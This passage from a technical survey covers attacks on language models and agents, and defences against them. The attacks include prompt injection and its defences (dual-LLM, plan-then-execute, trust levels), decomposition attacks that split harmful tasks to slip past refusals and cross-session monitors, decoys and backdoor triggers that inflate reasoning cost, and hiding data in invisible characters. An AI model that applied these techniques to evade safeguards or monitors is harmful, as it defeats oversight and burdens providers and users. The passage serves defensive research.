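| Final answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the three methods under normal conditions but the most accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. This protection seems to come from using separate contexts, because splitting the question within one context made the model more vulnerable than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did. Accuracy still fell by 9.2 points, probably because the user's message was included in the calls where the model wrote the sub-questions and chose the final answer.

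The protection was weaker against a different bias, in which the correct answer to every demonstration was option A. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and rose by 2.1 points with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the rise to chance and found no clear difference between the methods.

In the last row of the table, factored decomposition changed its answer after a corruption 3.5 times as often as an ordinary chain did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, but the same reliance on the written steps helps an attacker who can corrupt one. The method therefore suits applications where the question may contain misleading text but the sources for the sub-answers are trustworthy.

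Some of the accuracy was lost because sub-questions lacked the context they needed. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, got no useful answer and repeated it. The study tested only one model, and a newer one might do this less often.

### Planning before reading

This problem is more serious for agents, which can send emails or make payments, because they may carry out an instruction hidden in a document. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. Several of the paper's designs do this by separating task planning from document reading.

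In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another call, but it can change the email's contents.

How much protection this gives depends on how specific the plan is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits only to the commands for finding and moving files. A hidden instruction could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive, because the plan didn't specify which files to move or where.

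The dual-LLM design splits work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. If the task requires an email address from a document, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can use the label to have the software send an email to that address without seeing it, so an instruction disguised as an address never reaches the privileged model.

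The map-reduce design also separates documents from one another. To collect a month's invoices, the agent runs one isolated model per file, and each model may return only "yes" or "no". A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the answers for other files. This limits the damage because the answers don't depend on one another, unlike the sub-answers about the school trip.

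### A correct plan with a false value

None of these designs ensures that an extracted value is true. An isolated model could read the false coach price, return £500 in the required format and pass every check for hidden instructions. The privileged model's plan would be correct but still produce the wrong answer.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe the same problem with an invoice. A user asks an agent to save the invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. The invoice lists an attacker's bank account. The agent follows the user's plan exactly and pays the attacker, even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

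Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never shows the planner what the tools return. For later requests, the planner sees only descriptions of saved results, such as "invoice details", and not their contents. SPA also gives each value a trust level. A value made from several sources takes the lowest of their levels, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. With trust levels in a simple order, a tool that requires level T runs only if its inputs, with levels I₁ to Iₙ, satisfy

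$$\min(I_1, \ldots, I_n) \ge T$$

If an untrusted value decides whether an action takes place, that action counts as untrusted too.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, with 949 attack runs. The attacker knew which tools the injected task required. With the plan fixed in advance but no trust checks, the attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs, all in banking. With the checks, none succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

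The checks can block legitimate actions because they test where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the true and false coach prices both came from an untrusted page, the checks would stop the agent from booking at either price. About half of the runs with checks ended in a rejected plan, typically because the plan passed an untrusted value to a tool that required a trusted one. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for each input separately, or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check.

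The 0.4% figure probably makes fixed plans look safer against false values than they are. The benchmark's attacks mainly plant instructions in tool output, and fixed plans are best at stopping that kind of attack. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks hardly cover saved values that cause harm later, and they call for tests in which an attacker's value becomes an input to a sensitive action.

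### What the proofs cover

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves results about when such agents leak private data. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure in this sense if an attacker can learn from it only what the imaginary agent would also reveal.

This allows for intended disclosures. If a user has told an agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through a hidden instruction gains nothing new. Getting a password reset code that way would give the attacker something new.

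One theorem shows that an agent is secure if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem holds for any plan, but it assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the attacker cannot observe the exact timing of the agent's actions. Withdrawing the tools later leaves a gap in which data can leak. Once the tools are withdrawn, the agent can't use them for legitimate purposes either, such as replying to the email it has just read.

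Dongol writes that in the dual-LLM design, an injection can "only corrupt an answer". A corrupted answer can still leak data if the quarantined model has access to a secret. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model drafting an email could hide private information in invisible characters, and the privileged model would send the draft without seeing them.

Dongol's proofs confirm that a dual-LLM agent without labels on its data can leak. A version that labels each value and checks the labels before sending anything is secure unless the attacker can see the agent's requests, but it blocks even an honest reply. The proofs do not cover attacks that cause harm without revealing data, such as redirecting a payment to the wrong account.

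### Plans that have to change

A fixed plan works poorly when the next action depends on what the agent finds. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues for letting results from the outside world update both the plan and the security policy. This makes the agent more useful, but it also lets untrusted text influence the plan again, so the agent needs a reliable check on each update.

*PlanGuard* (2026) instead uses a separate planner that never sees retrieved data. The main agent works as usual, and the system compares each of its tool calls with the planner's reference plan. This can expose a call that the user's task doesn't require. However, the reference plan can't contain a value that appears only in a document, such as the account number on a new invoice, so it provides no independent check on that number.

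### Checking the value itself

A developer can limit false values by restricting what each sub-answer may be. A rule that coach prices must fall between £200 and £400 would reject £500, but an attacker who knew the rule could choose £399. At that price, three coaches would bring the cost of the trip to £1,917, which the school could still afford.

Independent sources give stronger protection. If isolated models read three separate coach companies' price lists and the program takes the middle price, one false price can't push the result outside the range of the other two. The developer needs to do this only for sub-answers that rely on outside text, since the rest of the calculation uses facts from the user.

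Some values, such as a supplier's bank account, have only one natural source. The agent can compare the account on an invoice with one the user has already verified, or ask the user to confirm a new one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so an agent should ask for confirmation only for the few values that matter most.

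## Harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking requests

Answering each part of a problem in a separate context can protect an honest user from hostile text, but it can also help someone conceal a harmful task. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into separate requests that each look harmless. A model that receives only one part at a time may never detect the overall task.

Suppose a newspaper runs a prize crossword and offers readers a chatbot that must not solve it for them. The chatbot refuses when someone pastes in the whole puzzle. But a single clue looks like an ordinary question about words, which many people ask for other reasons. An entrant who asks about each clue in a separate conversation can complete the grid without any single reply breaking the rule.

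Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put this formally. Let h be the harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ the requests. Together the requests achieve h, but none of them does so alone:

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

A filter that judges each request separately can't reliably stop a harmful task divided into harmless-looking requests, however well its developers train it, because the evidence it needs is in the other requests.

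Attackers already divide harmful tasks into harmless-looking requests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. The attackers' software split the operation into small tasks that resembled defensive security work, according to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

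### Was the help available anyway?

An attacker gains little by splitting a task if a web search or a freely downloadable model could have done all of it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier safety tests were too easy to rule this out. Most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in one popular test.

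They therefore measure misuse uplift, the advantage that a strong model with safeguards gives an attacker over a weak model without them. For a set of harmful tasks T, let r_attack be the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak the share that the weak model completes alone:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

To measure this, the researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models can answer when they don't refuse. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of candidates and kept about 1%, which left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. They treated an answer as correct when several strong models gave it, so some of the answers could be wrong.

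The simulated attacker had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which on its own did little better than guessing. The attacker could also call the strong model twelve times per question. The table shows the share of questions the attacker got right, with the researchers' improved version of the attack in the last column.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into sub-questions |
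|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Splitting the questions added about 50 points for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got few right when asked directly, but less than 4 points for o3-mini, which already got most of them right. On GPT-5, splitting was much more effective than the jailbreaks, but not on the Claude models. Refusals still provided some protection, since GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%.

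Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that splitting questions made GPT-4.1's results worse on WMDP, an older set of questions about hazardous subjects that leading models almost never refuse. The gains on refused questions therefore don't come simply from more calls or more computing time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found a similar drop in performance with factored decomposition. Splitting helps an attacker only when the direct question would fail, so a benchmark made of questions that models answer freely would miss the danger.

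The size of the uplift depends on the weak model used for comparison. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues kept only questions that two particular open-weight models usually got wrong, so the baseline was low by design. An attacker with a better open-weight model would need less help. The researchers reply that a commercial service can still offer things the attacker lacks, such as faster hardware or tools. They also found less uplift on a small set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

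### Agents that carry out the parts

An agent may do harm by acting, such as by falsifying a record, so the objection that the information was available anyway is weaker. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks include tampering with audit records, financial crime and data theft.

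A language model divided each task into 3 to 9 subtasks, with a mean of 6. The researchers gave the agent one subtask at a time and cleared the conversation after each one, so only changes to the simulated systems carried over.

Three safety classifiers that had played no part in creating the 1,522 subtasks assessed them one by one and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% as harmless. On a random sample of 150, a human reviewer agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time. Even so, a 3% flag rate amounts to about 46 subtasks, which could be spread across up to 18% of the tasks. A system that stopped a task at the first flag would therefore block some of these attacks.

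An attack counted as successful only if the agent met every condition for the harmful outcome. Fixed rules checked about three-quarters of these conditions, and a language model helped to judge the rest.

| Agent | Refused: whole task → split | Attack succeeded: whole task → split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% → 6% | 0% → 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 6% | 0% → 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 9% | 0% → 64% |
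| GLM-5.3 | 90% → 6% | 3% → 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% → 17% | 0% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% → 15% | 0% → 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% → 2% | 16% → 32% |

A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused more split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies, but most of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the work, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. Safety training therefore explains little of their lower success rates, and a more reliable agent might complete more of these attacks.

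As a control for uplift, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It completed none of them, even though it didn't refuse any. This shows that the tasks are hard for a weak model, but the researchers didn't report giving it the subtasks, which are easier. GLM-5.3 is a more troubling comparison because it completed more split tasks than Claude Opus 5 did, and an attacker can download it and run it privately, with no provider monitoring its use.

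### Keeping a record of each user

A provider can look for split tasks by keeping a record, or state, across requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first measured how well a classifier did without such a record. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, separated sub-questions of refused questions from sub-questions of permitted ones with an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

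They then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But false alarms increased considerably when the attacker's history also contained many ordinary questions.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested how much separate sessions help an attacker by giving nine models the same parts of two harmful projects in three ways. The attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when the parts were sent in a single message, 26% when they were spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when they were sent in separate sessions. An attack counted as successful if the replies met at least half of the criteria for a finished result. Some models, including GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

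Their detector, Magnet, records what the model has provided and ignores the reasons the user gave. Experts first list the components of each known type of attack. After each session j, a language model fills in a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, showing which components appeared in the replies. The user's record V has a one wherever any session did:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n$$

The program raises an alarm when V contains a large enough share of any one attack's components. In the crossword example, it would tick off each solved clue and raise the alarm once most of the grid was full. Ordinary conversations and repeated questions would add no new ticks.

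On 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its reported scores imply that about 95% of its alarms were correct. In practice, a much smaller share of Magnet's alarms would be correct because attackers are rare. If half the test cases were harmless, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of them. At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 users were attackers, Magnet would catch 75 of them and flag about 3,600 innocent people.

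Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have listed in advance, and the study covered just two kinds of harm.

### Alarms that come too early

Even within one conversation, a monitor can flag harm for the wrong reason. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that read the conversation as an agent worked through a task split into smaller requests. When the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful ones.

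A monitor's flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the goal. Only 14% to 50% of harmful conversations received such a flag, depending on the monitor. Almost all the rest were flagged too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. An early flag can still stop an attack, but an innocent user's conversation may contain the same steps.

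Pramod and colleagues then changed the conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want to know about the request, but interrupting the conversation adds no protection when the agent has already refused.

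Judging the agent's actions also helps detect prompt injections. A monitor that judged the intent of the requested tasks detected split tasks with an AUC of 0.96 but prompt injections with an AUC of only 0.52. When it judged the agent's actions instead, its AUC was 0.95 for split tasks and 0.99 for prompt injections.

### Requests spread over many accounts

Tracking each user's requests separately fails if the attacker opens several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests from all users as they arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

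They divided each cyberattack among several accounts and hid it in a stream of ordinary conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
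| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Even with a 1.5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. A real service probably has a far smaller share of attacks, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the ordinary traffic grew. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked attack it for two months. This led to improvements, but they conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

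Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose three new accounts each ask the chatbot about one crossword clue. They may belong to three strangers or to one entrant who will combine the answers. If both cases look identical to the provider, no defence based on what it sees can stop the entrant without also blocking the strangers.

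The provider is better off if honest users ask such questions from established accounts, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. But Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when attackers can keep trying after a refusal.

They tested defences on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. No defence they tried, including an adaptation of the cross-account grouping method, stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The test was deliberately hard, because an attacker's request looked just like an honest one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor did better because the parts of the attacks they tested it on were similar enough to group.

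### What the provider has to know about its users

Better protection against split tasks requires more information about who is asking. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger checks on identity or payment, like the ones banks use. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. People who can't or won't identify themselves could lose the service, and those who share a device or connection could come under suspicion because of what someone else did.

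The records are also sensitive. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Magnet's ticks reveal less than stored prompts would, but a model still has to read every session to produce them, and they form a lasting profile of what someone might be able to do. When a provider groups requests across accounts, it judges a person's conversation partly by how closely it resembles strangers' conversations.

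Some services may do little to track misuse across conversations. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly triggered copyright restrictions. Each new conversation began with the same safety behaviour, with no warning or extra scrutiny. This protects privacy but lets a user start again after every refusal. The study covered one minor kind of violation over a short period, so it can't rule out slower checks on accounts or closer attention to more serious misuse.

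Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can also divide the requests among several companies' models. Each company then sees only some of the requests, even if it can identify all its own users. To identify the whole task, the companies would have to share information about their customers' conversations, including those of innocent customers.

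## Attacks that make reasoning longer and costlier

An attacker can do damage without obtaining a wrong answer or a forbidden one, just by making a model reason for longer. The model determines how much it writes, and someone else pays for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{reason}} + L_{\text{out}})$$

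where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the input, the chain of thought and the final answer. On hard tasks the middle term is usually much larger than the last. The formula understates the cost of very long chains, because the model does more work per token as the text before it grows.

A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model pays for these tokens, often while charging its own users a flat fee or nothing. A model provider that sells flat-rate subscriptions bears the cost itself. Long chains also occupy processors needed for other people's requests. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, includes "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications.

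### Extra work hidden in a document

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed a decoy, a harmless but laborious problem, in text that an application retrieves. The model works through the decoy in its chain, which the user normally can't see, and then answers the user's question. Decoys that people find hard were not always the most effective. Three models averaged about 8,900 reasoning tokens on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and more than twice that on a simple logic puzzle.

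They tested nine reasoning models. The table gives average reasoning tokens for five of them, without and with the decoy.

| Model | Questions on long articles | Questions on short passages | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 160 → 7,440 | 1,300 → 7,710 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 160 → 6,120 | 1,180 → 5,680 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 150 → 2,940 | 1,030 → 5,770 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 220 → 4,450 | 380 → 710 |
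| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 140 → 2,870 | 670 → 1,810 |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on short passages. The decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on all three tasks, so this ratio is high mainly because o1's reasoning on short passages was so brief without the decoy.

On short passages, accuracy changed by no more than a point in eight of the nine models. On the murder mysteries, which take several steps of reasoning, it fell by 2 to 14 points in eight of the nine. Each model answered only about 50 mysteries, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the decoy interferes with harder questions.

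Newer models used more reasoning tokens under attack. On the long articles, o3-mini used about 2,200 and GPT-5 about 3,600, while Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 and the 2026 model Fable 5 about 3,900. Coding agents were vulnerable too. When Kumar and colleagues put decoys in skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a type of task), reasoning rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. Claude Code's output also grew from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, as agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy. The finished programs still passed every test, so a developer who checked only the result would not have noticed the attack.

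*CODE* (2026) develops this approach further by poisoning the document collection itself with contradictory material.

### Distractions and hostile puzzles

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, 2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that would disrupt a model on any mathematics problem. They ran an automated search against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried the successful sentences on reasoning models. Three worked across different problems: a piece of advice, a trivia fact and a misleading hint about the answer.

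The attack sentences were meant mainly to cause wrong answers, and longer replies were a side effect. Replies more than doubled in length in 6% of cases for o3-mini, 10% for o1, 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and 33% for a smaller model distilled from R1. The sentences probably caused only some of the doubling, because replies to the same question vary in length anyway and these figures do not correct for that.

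Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model specifically to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason at length. Ten models wrote an average of 18,759 tokens in response to these puzzles, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. The gap was much smaller for hard problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which took 11,926 tokens.

### A backdoor that causes verbosity

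An attacker who can poison training data can lengthen a model's reasoning without writing a laborious problem. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open-weight reasoning models on data that included poisoned examples. Each of these had a trigger in the question and heavily padded reasoning, but kept the correct answer. The trigger was an oddly formal instruction to be careful, which few users would type by accident.

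With the trigger present, reasoning became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. The researchers varied the amount of poisoned training data for two models, and in both, poisoning 10% of the data was enough to make every triggered chain more than twice the normal length.

They describe the answers as largely unaffected, but this is true mainly of the larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, and the 32-billion one lost at most 8%. The trigger with the longer of two kinds of padding cut accuracy on GSM8K by 82% in the smallest model and 86% in one of the 7-billion-parameter models. Failures on that scale would soon draw attention to the attack.

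*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a backdoor that traps the model in an endless reasoning loop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure unbounded drift. They distinguish it from overthinking, in which the extra text stays relevant and the model eventually stops on its own. Even a generous token limit ends a loop, but overthinking can be harder to detect because it can look like careful work.

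Comparisons between these attacks are hard to trust because each team's tests favour its own attack. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Liu, Li and colleagues found that their attack, BadThink, at least doubled the normal reasoning length in 94% of runs, while OverThink did so in only 20%. Kumar and colleagues, who developed OverThink, found that ReasoningBomb barely lengthened o1's reasoning. The attacks also need different kinds of access: to a document the application will retrieve, to an account with the service, or to the training data.

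### What the same attack costs under each method

If an attack makes a 500-token chain ten times as long, that chain uses 5,000 output tokens. Self-consistency over 40 such chains would then use 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000.

Voting doesn't protect the budget even when the attack affects only a minority of chains. If 12 of 40 chains reach a wrong answer, they usually lose the vote. If 12 of 40 chains are ten times too long, the operator still pays for them:

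$$28 \times 500 + 12 \times 5{,}000 = 74{,}000$$

That is 3.7 times the normal cost, and the effect on delay is worse. The chains can run at the same time, but a program that counts every vote must wait for the slowest chain. If an attack lengthens 5% of chains, it delays a single-chain system 5% of the time and a 40-chain vote 87% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

In least-to-most prompting, each call rereads the earlier text. Let b be the number of tokens in the facts and demonstrations, and let a be the number that each answered sub-question adds to the later prompts. Over k sub-questions, the model reads about

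$$kb + a\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens, so the input grows roughly with the square of k when there are many sub-questions. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses the same kind of growth defensively, to run up the costs of scammers' chatbots by keeping them busy over many rounds.

The next table assumes a 500-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning, which least-to-most divides evenly among five sub-questions. It leaves out the call that splits the problem. Each cell shows the number of tokens before and after the reasoning becomes ten times longer, and the last column shows how many tokens the user has to wait for.

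| Method | Input | Output | Output in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 500 → 500 | 500 → 5,000 | 500 → 5,000 |
| Self-consistency, 40 chains at once | 20,000 → 20,000 | 20,000 → 200,000 | 500 → 5,000 |
| Least-to-most, five sub-questions | 3,500 → 12,500 | 500 → 5,000 | 500 → 5,000 |

With 20 sub-questions of 100 tokens each, the least-to-most input would rise from 29,000 tokens to 200,000. Input tokens are generally cheaper than output tokens, so this would still cost less than the vote. Lengthening an early sub-answer adds the most cost. In the five-part example, adding 900 tokens to the first sub-answer also adds 3,600 input tokens, because the extra text is included in the input of each of the four later calls. A program that passes on only the short answers, without the reasoning, avoids this growth.

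Least-to-most prompting can't avoid the delay from longer reasoning, because its calls have to run in order. If each of five sub-questions needed its own 500-token chain and an attack made every chain ten times longer, the user would wait for 25,000 tokens. With self-consistency, the user would wait for 5,000 if the chains ran in parallel.

### Token caps and honest hard questions

The simplest defence is to cap the length of each reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile and measured how much computing time those requests took.

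| Cap on each reply | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Drop in honest requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

By these figures, a hostile request took about 16 times as much computing time as a legitimate one under the highest cap and 3.4 times as much under the lowest. The legitimate requests were simple factual questions, so the gap would be smaller on a service that handles harder requests.

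However, such a service could not use the lowest cap. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on the AIME problems and 21,538 on the hostile puzzles. A cap low enough to cut off its output on most of the puzzles would also cut it off on many of the AIME problems, and the customer could pay for an incomplete answer or none.

Lower effort settings also reduce the extra reasoning without preventing it. Kumar and colleagues' decoy raised o1's reasoning from 810 tokens to 10,180 at high effort and from 350 to 4,940 at low effort, which is still a 14-fold increase.

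### Budgets that adapt to the question

A better system would stop each chain when further reasoning no longer helps. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how much this could save. Six open-weight reasoning models wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions. The researchers then cut every chain at many points and sampled 16 answers from each point.

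On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the chain first reached its highest measured accuracy. Accuracy at the end was 9 points below that peak, although picking the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the peak.

They then calculated the fewest tokens needed to match the accuracy of full reasoning under three strategies. Switching reasoning fully on or off for each question needed 71.4% of the normal token count, setting a separate cap for each question needed 35.0%, and choosing a stopping point for each chain needed 14.2%. These figures are ideal because they assume knowing in advance how accurate the model would be at every point. One published method of each kind fell well short of these savings.

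The questions in this study were also not designed as attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the available defences come from work on efficiency, not security. An attacker can mislead a system that sets its reasoning budget by apparent difficulty, because a decoy makes the input look harder. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the budget from the user's question, without the retrieved text. That would help against a poisoned web page but not against a user who submits a puzzle designed to prolong reasoning.

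Removing the decoy would save more than limiting it, but Kumar and colleagues' attempts had side effects. Rewording the retrieved text cut reasoning from about six times its normal length to at most 1.5 times, but accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% without an attack. All the accuracy figures in this test are multiples of ten, so the test probably used very few questions.

### Stopping a vote early

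Self-consistency offers another saving, because a program can stop sampling once the winner is clear. One rule, which Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe, looks at the vote counts s₁ and s₂ of the two leading answers. It estimates the probability that the leader really is the model's modal answer:

$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}$$

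With a 95% threshold, the program can stop after four chains if they all agree. If one chain disagrees, it needs seven chains, six of which agree.

Rules of this kind greatly reduce the number of chains sampled on ordinary questions. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) reports two to four times fewer samples, with an average accuracy loss below 0.1%. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the model's confidence, cut the average from 16 chains to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy. The saving depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.1% fewer chains on GSM8K but only 33.8% fewer on the harder MATH problems.

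In the earlier example, stopping after four chains cuts normal token use from 20,000 to 2,000 and token use under attack from 200,000 to 20,000. The attack still multiplies token use by ten, because early stopping limits the number of chains but not their length. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that these methods let every chain they start run to its end. They also run the chains one after another, so the user would wait for 20,000 tokens from four lengthened chains, instead of 5,000 if the chains ran in parallel. An attack that also made the chains disagree would force the program to sample more of them. Yang, Li and colleagues note that skipping the vote when a single chain would do saves more than stopping it early.

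A customer who pays per chain also has to trust the provider's count. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can generate extra chains and reorder them so that each one seems necessary under the stopping rule. This works best on hard questions, where the leading answers are close. Even the strongest possible statistical audit still allowed some overcharging when its false accusation rate was limited to 10%.

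### Limits on each user

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests limiting how many tokens each user can consume over time. This allows an occasional very long chain, so it restricts legitimate users with hard questions less than a low cap on every reply would. It also accounts for the extra tokens a malicious puzzle consumes, whereas a limit on requests counts the puzzle the same as a greeting. An attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

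The same limit can penalize the victim of a poisoned document, because the tokens count against the user whose question led the application to retrieve it. To counter these attacks, a developer could track spending by source as well as by user, and stop retrieving documents that repeatedly lead to unusually long chains of thought.

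## Inspecting the reasoning, and the risks of showing it

A program can detect an unusually long chain of thought by counting tokens, but many corrupted chains are of ordinary length. To find those, a person or another model has to read the steps. Reading can expose an attack if one of the steps is wrong, or if the steps are sound but the answer doesn't follow from them, so a check should look for both problems.

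### Comparing the steps with the answer

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, designed a defence for people who use a model through a commercial service and may be using a prompt that a third party has corrupted. They assumed that a backdoor makes the model jump from the trigger to the attacker's answer without working through the question. So they asked the model the question again, with a demonstration that considers every option before choosing one. GPT-4 then checked the new response and raised an alarm if its answer differed from the original, or if its reasoning contradicted the original answer or mentioned a trigger or a special rule.

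In one example, the attacker wanted the model to choose option C every time. The question was what a person can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model wrote that comparing the two can help estimate distance, which was option D, and then chose C, the object's size.

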